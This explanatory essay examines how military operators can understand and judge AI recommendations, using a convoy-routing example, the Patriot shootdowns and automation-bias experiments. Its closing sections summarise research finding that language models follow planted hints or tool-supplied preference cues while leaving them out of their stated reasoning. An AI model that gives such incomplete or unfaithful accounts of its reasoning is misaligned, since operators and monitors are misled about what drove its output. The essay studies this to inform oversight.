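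The total is still 54 out of 90, so the 60% is perfectly calibrated. But the chance in each case is either 33% or 67%, depending on which bridge the driver meant. At 33%, which is below the 40% threshold, the convoy should take the short road. Moss sees only the 60%, so the best he can do is send all 90 convoys the long way, and he will. Ferrer can read the driver's report and find out whether tonight's case is one of the 18 where the chance is 33%.

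Calibration is a property of a set of cases, and any single case belongs to many sets. The testers could publish a separate figure for misplaced reports, but only if they had thought of that category and collected enough examples. Tonight's case will have other features for which nobody has tallied results. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a system is useful. Of the original 1,000 bridges, 100 are down, so a system that gave every bridge a 10% chance of being down would be perfectly calibrated, but it would never recommend a detour.

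A calibrated figure is still worth considering. If an operator knows nothing that sets this case apart, 60% is the right probability for her to use.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, U.S. Army Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is an air defense system that can fire at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) describes what went wrong. Hawley, an Army psychologist, has worked with the system for more than 35 years, and the Army asked his laboratory to study the shootdowns.

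Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorize each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded skies, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to authorize each shot. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was very pleased with the system and kept using the automatic mode. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper but did not persuade the people responsible for the system and its training.

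In Lee and See's terms, the Army based its trust in Patriot on performance and gave too little thought to purpose. It had gained confidence in the system from engagements with ballistic missiles, and it kept that confidence when using the system where many friendly aircraft were flying.

In 2003 the system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defense. Afterward, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up the F-18. These two shootdowns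 were among only 11 engagements in the war.

Hawley concludes that the Army had trusted the system naively and trained crews in rote drills instead of teaching them when to doubt it. In his view, a system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules require about human control. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army taught them.

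Hawley had predicted such accidents and may be inclined to see them as confirmation, but his account includes details that complicate the explanation that people trusted the system too much. That explanation fits the Tornado accident better than the F-18 one. By the time of the F-18 accident, commanders already doubted the system enough to hold its launchers back. The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. He needed to know what his order would do, and trusting Patriot's accuracy less would not have told him.

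The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added incidents like these to their training. According to Hawley, similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He argues that crews must build trust through experience and learn when it is warranted.

Being more suspicious of machines can also be dangerous. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

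### Experiments on bad advice

Psychologists call the tendency to over-rely on machines *automation bias*. It leads people to act on bad advice (errors of commission) and to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (errors of omission). A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found more of these errors with aids whose accuracy was consistently very high than with aids whose accuracy varied, so a machine's remaining mistakes can be harder to catch when it has a better record.

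In the experiments below, the researchers scripted the advice instead of using a working AI system. The experiments therefore provide evidence about people, but don't show how good AI advice was at the time or is now.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 participants, who were not soldiers. Each participant saw eight images in quick succession, marked with enemy or ally symbols, and then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answers in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. Those who thought the robot more intelligent changed their minds more often. Participants could not look at the marked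 images again and never learned who had been right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was random.

A larger experiment let people check more for themselves. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, each person spent ten rounds judging whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

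People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to follow its advice. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. People who got no answers right in practice switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Someone who can barely do the task has good reason to take advice, so a group that switches more often isn't necessarily following the machine too much.

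Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had some university education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other differences.

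Military training may explain the gap, but the study can't show this. The cadets were volunteers from a selective academy, and the civilians had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. The civilians also averaged only 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets averaged 77%. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

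The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That would make undue distrust far more common than automation bias, but the figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they report 516 trials for the cadets, close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions ≈ 524). If they counted all of those trials, they would have recorded a cadet who was right from the start, and with whom the AI agreed, as rejecting correct advice.

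The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% against 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, and an officer should give more weight to a tested system. But in this experiment the advisers labelled as tested were no more accurate than the others, because the researchers had assigned correct and incorrect advice independently of the label. The cadets could not have known this, since the label gave no success rate and did not say who had done the testing.

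## What it takes to understand a recommendation

An operator can learn from a good test record how often a system is right, but not why the detour is the right choice tonight. Suppose Moss asks the system for its reason, and the screen adds "because the bridge is probably down". If the system is as reliable as he thinks, he already knew he should take the detour. He can now also state the reason, but he may still not understand why the detour is right.

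Duncan Pritchard uses a house fire to illustrate the difference between knowing why something happened and understanding why, an example Hannon discusses in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*. Faulty wiring has burned down a family's home, and the father tells his young son so. The boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard thinks the boy doesn't understand why the house burned down, but does know why, because he learned the cause from someone who knows it.

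Moss is better placed than the boy to understand the recommendation, since he knows what a fallen bridge means for a convoy. But the line on his screen leaves out half of the reason. He could repeat it perfectly without suspecting that, with the same 60% chance of a fallen bridge, the system would have recommended the short road if the detour had taken 20 hours instead of 10.

### Hills's six abilities

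In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills describes in detail what people like the boy lack. She calls it *cognitive control*, an ability to work with the connection between a fact and the reason for it. To understand why something is so, a person must believe the fact, believe the right reason for it, and be able, at least in favorable circumstances, to do six things. In the table below, the fact is that the detour is the right choice. The reason is that the bridge has a 60% chance of being down, and that a wasted trip takes 25 hours while the detour takes 10.

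| Ability | In the bridge example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of the fact | A colleague goes through the risk and the two delays, and Ferrer can follow each step. |
| Explain the fact in one's own words | She tells her drivers why they are going the long way, without reading out the message. |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Given only the 60% and the two delays, she works out that the detour is better. |
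| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | For another bridge with a 30% risk and the same delays, she concludes that the short road is better, because its average delay is 7.5 hours. |
| Given the fact, find the right reason | Told only that the detour is right, and shown the map and the reports, she picks out the risk at the bridge and the cost of turning back, and not the better surface of the long road. |
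| Given a similar fact, find the right reason for it | Told that another convoy rightly took the short road at the same 60% risk, she checks the map and finds that its detour would have cost 20 hours. |

Moss could acquire some of these abilities, or appear to, by memorizing a longer message. The two that involve similar cases are the hardest to fake, because he would have to deal with a convoy the message never mentioned. A mechanic who understands engines can similarly make sense of one she has never seen before.

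Hills holds that understanding comes in degrees, and a person can have more or less of each ability. For example, an officer may easily handle a longer detour but not know what to do when the cargo is blood that will spoil.

### Woodward's test

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher of science James Woodward offers a single test that covers much of the above. He argues that a good explanation enables people to say what would have happened if one of its factors had been different. For example, without the driver's report, the chance of a fallen bridge would have been 33%, below the 40% threshold, and the short road would have been better. The short road would also have been better if the detour took 16 hours, because its average delay with a 60% chance of a fallen bridge is only 15 hours. Changing the color of the trucks would have changed nothing, and knowing which factors make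 no difference is also part of understanding.

Woodward calls the relevant kind of change an *intervention*. It alters one factor from outside and leaves everything else alone, except for whatever depends on that factor. A barometer usually falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger won't bring on bad weather, so the storm doesn't depend on the barometer. Similarly, if someone had stopped the driver from making his report, the system would have recommended the short road, but the bridge would still have been down. The report helps explain why the system advises the detour, but not why the bridge is down. An operator who confuses the two may see the recommendation change because a radio has failed and think the short road has become safer.

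Such questions require understanding. In Stephen Grimm's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) summarizes, a person who understands something has a kind of mental map of what depends on what. The map is "mobile" because each item on it can take different values. The person must be able to change a value and see which others change with it, not just agree that the map is correct.

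### Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a form of knowledge or something more. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?*, argues that it is a form of knowledge, as do Kareem Khalifa and Paulina Sliwa. This view goes back to Aristotle, for whom understanding something meant knowing its causes. Hills and Pritchard think that a person can have one without the other.

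Pritchard's boy is supposed to have knowledge without understanding. One reply is that he knows only a true sentence about wiring and fire, not how the fire depends on the wiring, which Grimm thinks a person must know in order to understand. Khalifa adds that the abilities involved in understanding are "especially unspecial", since scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another. Even ordinary knowledge seems to require some ability. For example, someone who knows that a traffic light is red would normally have noticed if it had been green.

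Hills also argues that a person can understand why something is so without knowing why. She imagines a student who learns from a good history book that Napoleon was organized, tactically astute and ruthless, and works out that he was a great general. The student can explain this and apply the same reasoning to Wellington. Then a teacher whom the student has every reason to trust says, purely out of dislike for Napoleon, that he was not a great general, and the student ignores the teacher. Hills thinks the student still understands why Napoleon was a great general but no longer knows why, because the student has no good answer to the teacher. Hannon doesn't share this intuition, and Sliwa points out that "I understand why, but I don't know why" sounds wrong.

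Cases of luck divide philosophers in the same way. Suppose a man in a totalitarian state picks up the only accurate history book in a room full of forgeries. Hills and Pritchard think he can come to understand the events it describes, even though he doesn't know about them because he picked the accurate book by luck. But people don't seem to draw this distinction. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2018), whose experiments Hannon reports, told participants about Becky, who sees a chestnut explode when a blacksmith hits it with a hammer and believes the hammer caused it. She is right, but only by luck, because the hot anvil usually makes the chestnuts explode just before the hammer lands. Some participants rated whether she knew why the chestnut exploded, and others rated whether she understood why. The two sets of ratings did not differ significantly.

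An operator can leave this dispute unsettled, but she could make mistakes like those in the examples. Suppose Ferrer has worked out why the detour is right, and a reliable intelligence officer then warns her that the enemy planted the driver's report. The warning is a *defeater*, information that removes or weakens the support for an existing belief. If the report is worthless, she should take the short road. Now suppose the officer has confused two drivers and the report is sound. If Ferrer ignores him without checking, she will make the right choice and be able to explain it fully. Hills could say that she still understands, but she would also have ignored the warning if it had been true.

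The two sides also suggest different ways to check whether an officer is ready to judge a recommendation. If understanding is knowledge, her headquarters should ask where her beliefs came from and whether she has dealt with the objections to them. If it is a set of abilities, the headquarters should give her a changed problem and see what she does. It should do both, because an officer could send the convoy down the wrong road by reasoning perfectly from a forged report or by failing to work out what follows from excellent sources.

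### Grasping an explanation

Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, starts from the simple view that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it, and then asks what grasping is. In one of his examples, a physics student has to explain why a block slides down a smooth slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down, and the push of the slope against the block turns its motion along the slope. Beginners find this push hard to see because the slope appears to be doing nothing. A student can learn by rote to draw the arrow for it in the standard diagram. She then knows and believes the correct explanation, but in an unfamiliar problem she leaves the arrow out or puts it in the wrong place.

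Strevens concludes that grasping something means being able to recognize cases of it. Grasp improves as one tells real cases from false ones more reliably (*accuracy*) and can deal with a wider range of cases (*scope*). He regards grasp and the security that turns a true belief into knowledge as independent merits.

In the bridge example, the independence of the two pieces of evidence corresponds to the push of the slope. Any officer can learn the rule that one may multiply the two likelihood ratios only if the driver's report is independent of the radar image. An officer who understands the rule can also spot violations of it. She may see the problem at once if the driver looked at the image before reporting, but miss it if he heard about the bridge from a mechanic who had seen the image. A similar problem arises if the system adds a report from a second driver, who stopped at the same bend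 in the same fog as the first. Even if the two men never spoke, the fog could have misled both of them, so the second report adds less than it seems to.

Strevens doesn't count a case that someone can recognize only with another agent's help. A museum visitor who can identify fossils only by reading the labels has no grasp of what makes something a trilobite. He does allow instruments, since scientists can recognize things like electric charge only indirectly, for example by reading a meter. An operator who has to rely on a screen to mark two reports as "independent" is in much the same position as the museum visitor, even though the screen may look like an instrument, because she has no way of noticing when the mark is wrong.

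On this account, grasp is only a first step toward understanding. A child who has just learned what a prime number is can recognize primes but do almost nothing else with them. An officer might likewise see that two reports share a source but not know how this affects the recommendation. She also needs the abilities Hills describes, because they include drawing the conclusion.

### Whether a machine can pass on understanding

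A traveler can learn when the next train leaves by asking someone who knows. It is less clear whether people can come to understand something just by being told, and this affects what to expect from a machine that explains its own recommendations.

Pritchard and Hills doubt that being told something is enough to understand it. If understanding is an ability, it is hard to pass on just by telling, in the same way that nobody learns to ride a bicycle just by hearing how. Pritchard adds that someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides will normally keep asking questions, because she wants to see how it does so.

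Sliwa, Kenneth Boyd and Federica Malfatti think that an explanation from someone else can be enough for understanding. In Grimm's example, someone arrives late for a meeting and explains, "Traffic." The listener understands immediately because he already knew about cars, roads and rush hours and lacked only one fact. Boyd holds that understanding can pass from one person to another much as knowledge does, provided that the listener already has the right concepts. He answers the objection that everyone has to grasp a connection for themselves by replying that everyone also has to do their own believing, and people can still learn facts from each other.

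The tides and traffic cases are compatible if what a listener gains from an explanation depends on what she already understands. If the system displays both pieces of evidence, their weights and the two delays, Ferrer may need nothing more. For an officer who has never thought about how evidence combines, the same display is a longer version of "because the bridge is probably down". He can repeat it, and he may understand a little more than before, but he couldn't apply it to a different bridge. So a machine's explanations will be most helpful to people who were already close to understanding.

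For those who were not, Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, suggests a slower method. He defines understanding as systematic knowledge of what depends on what, and argues that teachers can pass it on by extended telling, as in a series of history lectures. Good teaching also trains students to find things out for themselves. Chemistry students, for example, already know from the textbook how a laboratory experiment will turn out, but they do it to learn how to run experiments. Officers could practice similarly on convoys with altered reports and delays, working out each answer before seeing the system's.

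Greco also distinguishes two roles that telling can play. One is to share information among colleagues, who can reasonably accept it with little scrutiny because someone in their group has already checked it. The other is to bring in new information from outside, as when a salesman makes claims to a car buyer, who has to examine them before accepting them. A machine's explanation of tonight's advice may appear on the same screen as the staff's own reports, but nobody in the headquarters has checked it, so an operator should treat it more like the salesman's claims.

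Unlike a printed explanation, a language model lets an operator keep asking questions. She can ask what the advice would be without the driver's report, or with a longer detour, and so satisfy the curiosity that Pritchard describes. This may be a good way to learn. But while the model supplies all the answers, she has shown only the first of Hills's abilities, following someone else's explanation. She can test whether she has the others by writing down her own answer before asking for the model's.

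### The feeling of understanding

A person can't tell whether she understands a recommendation just by noticing whether the explanation makes sense to her. Carl Hempel, who did much to shape the modern study of explanation, was wary of the idea of understanding because a worthless explanation can satisfy people completely. Henk de Regt responded by arguing that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding itself.

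A person can understand something without feeling that she does, or at least without good reason to feel that way. Finnur Dellsén imagines a student, Alice, who has failed every assignment this year. When she encounters geometry for the first time, she has an unsuspected talent for it and proves Pythagoras's theorem on her own. The attempt seems to her no different from her failures, so she has good reason to think she has failed again. Similarly, a junior officer might correctly answer every what-if question about a convoy and still be convinced that she is out of her depth.

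The opposite case is more dangerous to an operator. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a self-proclaimed psychic who sees a stranger trip and believes that he caused the fall. His friends humor him, so he has some reason to believe in his powers. His beliefs fit together, but he has no idea why the stranger fell. Wayne Riggs calls this sense that things fit together *intelligibility*, and it doesn't require that any of them be true. Language models are very good at producing text that fits together, so an explanation of the detour can be clear, orderly and persuasive even if the driver wasn't talking about this bridge.

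Linda Zagzebski has argued that understanding is transparent, meaning that if you seem to yourself to understand something, you do. Hills and J. D. Trout deny this, and everyday speech supports them. A student with a bad grade says, "I thought I understood this", and accepts that she was mistaken. Operators are rarely graded, but they can test their understanding by changing the problem. An officer who feels sure he understands the detour can ask himself what he would do if the driver withdrew his report. If he has no idea, he should trust that result over the feeling.

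### What the operator has to understand

So far, "understanding the recommendation" has meant understanding why the detour is right. An operator might instead want to understand how the software works, or how the system arrived at this output. A person can understand any one of these without understanding the others.

Greco distinguishes the *object* of understanding, the thing one understands, from the *vehicle*, the representation through which one understands it. A driver who looks at the fuel gauge is usually thinking about the fuel, and the gauge is the vehicle. The gauge can become the object, for instance if the needle sticks and she starts to wonder how it works. In the same way, an officer who reads "detour advised" is normally thinking about the road. If she begins to wonder about the machine, she is studying a representation of the situation instead of the situation. Sometimes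 she should, but she could understand the software completely and still not know whether engineers had repaired the bridge that morning.

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can understand something through a machine whose workings are obscure. She begins with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighborhoods. He placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin that had fewer than 30% of its own kind among its neighbors. After enough moves, the board was segregated, even though the rule let coins stay where most of their neighbors were of the other kind. What one learns about neighborhoods from the model doesn't depend on whether it runs on a board or a computer, or on which programming language it uses. But it did depend on evidence that real people move for such reasons. Until researchers found some, decades later, the model showed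 only how segregation could arise, not why it does.

Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*, where the link is the connection between a model and the part of the world it is about. She compares three neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers. All three are about equally obscure, even to their builders. The first detects skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting the look of a mole with cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The second predicts diseases from patients' records, and its link is weaker. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for that at routine checkups. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network tracks doctors' decisions to order tests as well as the course of the disease.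 The third guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers offered it as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also picks up grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with that theory. She concludes that it explains nothing about the origins of sexual orientation, however accurate its guesses are.

Sullivan argues that the obscurity can't be what makes the difference, since it is the same in all three cases. She adds that if people knew only a model's inputs and outputs, they could understand little through it, unless they already knew what it was calculating. But they usually also know how developers trained the network, and can test roughly which features it uses. One such test can expose a network that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Sullivan has since said that these higher-level features and their connection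 to the world matter most, rather than the inner details. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which capture a pattern without describing what produces it.

The routing system could have the same weakness as the disease network. Suppose a headquarters orders a radar pass only when someone has reported trouble at a bridge. A network that learns from past cases may then treat the existence of a radar image as a sign that the bridge has fallen. It would do well in tests. But if the army bought more drones and took radar images of every bridge every morning, the existence of an image would no longer suggest that a bridge had fallen. To foresee this failure, an operator needs to know that the system uses the existence of an image as evidence, and why images used to be taken, but she doesn't need to read the network's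 code.

Sullivan's argument is about understanding a kind of phenomenon, such as skin cancer or segregation. An operator has to decide about one bridge, so she often needs to know the reasons for a particular output, though she can do without the network's inner details. Even excellent evidence that drivers' reports are a good guide to fallen bridges won't help her if tonight's driver meant a crossing ten kilometers upstream and the screen doesn't show that the advice depends on his report.

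How many of those reasons she needs to know depends on how much she relies on the output. Lund needed none of them, because he checked everything himself and gave the system's advice no weight. But an officer who wants to combine the system's 60% with something she has learned herself must know what evidence that figure already includes. Suppose a driver tells Ferrer that the bridge is out. If the system used this driver's report, the chance that the bridge is out is still 60%. If he is a second driver, equally reliable and independent of the first, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5 (1.5 × 3), and the chance to 82%. If the detour took 18 hours, the threshold for taking it would be 72% (18 ÷ 25), so the convoy should take the short road in the first case and the long road in the second. If Ferrer doesn't know whose report the system used, she could choose the wrong road even if she understands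 bridges, rivers and delays.

She doesn't need to know every figure exactly. If the radar image had a likelihood ratio of 5 instead of 4.5, the chance would be about 63% instead of 60%, and the detour would still be right. Her picture doesn't have to be literally true in every part, either. Scientists use the ideal gas law, which assumes that molecules take up no space, to understand real gases, and this does no harm as long as they know it is an idealization. The system's assumption that a convoy always loses 25 hours on a wasted trip is similar. An officer can safely use it if she knows that 25 hours is an average and that a convoy with a slow recovery vehicle may lose 40.

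She needs to understand the situation well enough to answer the what-if questions that could plausibly come up before the trucks arrive. That means knowing what the convoy is for, what drawbacks each road has for it, and what could make either road impassable. The situation is also what she is most likely to know better than the machine, since much of the information comes from her orders and from people she can call.

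She needs to know least about the machine's workings, mainly what kinds of evidence it uses, how it combines them, what it is designed to minimize and where it tends to fail. She can usually leave the details to the engineers, but how many depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) that greater risks call for stronger outside evidence that a model is sound and more transparency about the model itself. By that standard, an officer who receives a ranked list of targets should expect to know far more about the system behind it than one who is deciding how to route a load of flour.

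## Finding what the recommendation depends on

To find out what the advice to detour depends on, an operator first has to know what the system compared the detour with. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, Tim Miller argues that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the general form of the question as "Why P rather than Q?" P is the *fact*, and Q is the *foil*, the alternative that the person expected but often doesn't state.

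The reasons for preferring the detour depend on the foil, the alternative it is compared with. The detour is better than the short road because of the risk at the bridge and the length of the two delays. If the foil is a third road that crosses the river at a ford, the bridge is irrelevant and the depth of the water matters. If the foil is waiting an hour for a drone to fly over the bridge, the effect of an hour's delay matters. The routing system compared only the two roads, so its advice isn't evidence that the detour is better than the ford or the wait.

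The philosopher Peter Lipton held that the answer should cite a difference between the fact and the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) illustrates this with a picture of a bird. If someone asks why a program did not label it a magpie, describing the bird's beak, feathers, wings and feet doesn't help, because magpies have those too. A better answer would mention the magpie's white coloring and larger wingspan. Lipton added that such answers are easier to give than full ones because they don't require knowing every cause. Ferrer can explain the choice between two roads without knowing why the bridge collapsed.

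According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks that traditional theories can deal with those that are. Even if he is right, an operator needs the contrast because she has to choose between options.

### Changing the inputs

The operator next lists the inputs, which are the starting chance, the two pieces of evidence, the assumption that they are independent, and the two delays. The operator then changes one input, keeping the others fixed. Without the image, the odds are 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, a chance of 25%. Without the driver's report, the chance is 33%, as before. Both figures are below the 40% threshold, so the advice to detour depends on both pieces of evidence.

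Leaving out the driver's report is different from supposing that he drove past and reported nothing wrong. Leaving it out gives a 33% chance that the bridge is out. In the earlier count, drivers report the bridge out at 60% of fallen bridges and 20% of standing ones, so they make no such report at 40% and 80%. If the driver passed the bridge and didn't report it out, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and the chance falls to 20%. An officer who asks "what if the driver hadn't reported it?" should say which case she means.

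Two changes that don't affect the advice separately can reverse it together. If the starting chance were 5%, the final chance would be about 42%, and the detour would still be right. The detour would also be right if it took 11 hours, which would raise the threshold to 44%. But with both changes, the 42% chance would be below the 44% threshold, and the convoy should take the short road.

Changing one input at a time is most misleading when either of two inputs would be enough. Suppose that a week of heavy rain has raised the starting chance to 20%, which is odds of 1/4, and that everything else is as before:

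| Evidence used | Starting chance 10% | Starting chance 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Image and driver's report | 60%, detour | 77%, detour |
| Image only | 33%, short road | 53%, detour |
| Driver's report only | 25%, short road | 43%, detour |
| Neither | 10%, short road | 20%, short road |

In the right-hand column, the advice stays the same when an officer removes the image. It also stays the same when she puts the image back and removes the driver's report. She might conclude that the advice depends on neither. If she then learned that the image was of another bridge, and later that the driver had meant another crossing, she would dismiss both corrections and send the convoy on a detour that no evidence supports.

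She can avoid this by removing inputs in combination, though the number of combinations grows quickly, from 4 for two inputs to 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Checking the percentage as well as the advice also helps. Removing the image lowers the chance from 77% to 43%, so the image matters even though the advice stays the same without it.

With a language model, she has to rerun the request after each change. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same input can produce different answers and explanations on different runs, so she should first repeat the unchanged request a few times. Otherwise she may mistake random variation for an effect of her change.

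### One output, many counterfactuals

An explanation can state the result of such a change directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed *counterfactual explanations* of automated decisions, which describe a change to the input that would have led to a different output. These are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, without examining the software. In a medical example from Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, and the explanation is that it would have rated him low-risk if the pressure had been 110. For the convoy, an explanation might be that the system would have recommended the short road if the detour had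 taken 16 hours.

A contrastive explanation instead describes how two outcomes differ. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the two kinds of explanation are hard to tell apart when there are only two possible outcomes, as with two roads, but are distinct when there are many.

One objection to counterfactual explanations is that many of them fit the same output. The system would also have recommended the short road if the image had been missing, if the driver's report had been missing, or if a wasted trip had meant losing 16 hours instead of 25. All of these are true, so whoever picks one can steer the reader. A radar vendor could mention only the image, while someone who wants to blame a person could mention only the driver.

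A common reply is to choose the smallest change that reverses the output. This works well if the inputs share a scale, but there is no obvious way to compare six more hours of driving with one missing report. Another reply is to give several counterfactuals that involve different inputs, or to choose among them by what the reader needs. An officer with a convoy on the road, for example, needs to know what could still change tonight. Both replies make the explanations more useful, but a single counterfactual still shows only one thing that the output depends on and doesn't rule out others.

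### What the output depends on and what the bridge depends on

The advice depends on the image and the report, but the bridge's condition doesn't, just as a storm doesn't depend on the barometer. The image and the report are useful as evidence because they depend on the bridge's condition. A fallen span tends to produce an image like this one and a report from a worried driver.

This suggests a test for any feature that affects the output. The operator imagines that the bridge is standing and asks whether the feature would probably have been different. The image passes, because only 20% of standing bridges produce one like it. But if the system gives more weight to reports in the army's standard format, retyping the driver's radio message in that format would raise the 60%. That increase would be unjustified, because the format would have been the same whether or not the bridge had fallen.

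*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four language models evaluate sources. It found that the models responded to whether the description of a source's method sounded scientific, but hardly at all to whether its statistics were possible. Letting the models reason step by step before answering did not correct this.

### Whether a language model's stated reasons are faithful

Ferrer can rerun the bridge calculation because she has the formula. With a language model, an operator usually has only the reasons the model writes. Those reasons are *faithful* if they match what the output depended on. The model may write them in a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text before its answer, or in an explanation for the reader. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that users often see only a summary of the chain of thought, or none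 of it.

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and looking at the cases where the model switches to A. If the reasoning does not mention the professor, it has left out something that the answer depended on. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested several kinds of hint on three small models and found that the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of such cases.

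They object to calling all of this reasoning unfaithful, because a short text can be accurate without listing every influence. In many of their tests, replacing such reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the text had made some difference. They also had the models reason about the same question repeatedly. Over 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, though the other two stayed below 50%. Repetition hardly increased the chance of mentioning hints in the question's formatting. Some of the reasoning may therefore be incomplete rather than false, but either can mislead an operator. If the advice depended on a line in a commander's email and the explanation mentions only the bridge, she will look for mistakes in the wrong place.

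A model's final answer often reveals less about what influenced it than the chain of thought does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which one of 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models chose the wrong answer that a hint suggested. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer, and in another 11.8%, they appeared in neither. The 55.4% figure varied by model, from 19.6% to 94.7%. Young's keyword search can miss paraphrases, but the differences between models are too large for that alone to explain.

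An AI agent on a military staff would also read emails and files, and influences from these are harder to see. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political ones, either in the user's message or through a software tool. The information either stated the preference or left the model to infer it. When answers followed the preference, the reasoning recorded a decision to do so less often if the information came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points across all 15 models. It also recorded this less often when the model had to infer the preference. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between message and tool in seven models but widened it in four.

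More encouragingly, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which the reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task, although another study found that models can keep producing reasoning long after settling on an answer. Training can also help. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a physics question with a planted comment that marked a wrong answer as correct. After training, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was deferring to the comment and that the marked answer seemed physically wrong, so an officer reading it would know what to check.

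It is hard to look up how faithful a given product is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure them differently, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety framework reports. Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that a chain of thought is useful for communication and monitoring but should not count as an explanation of the model without further checks.

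### Asking the model what would change its answer

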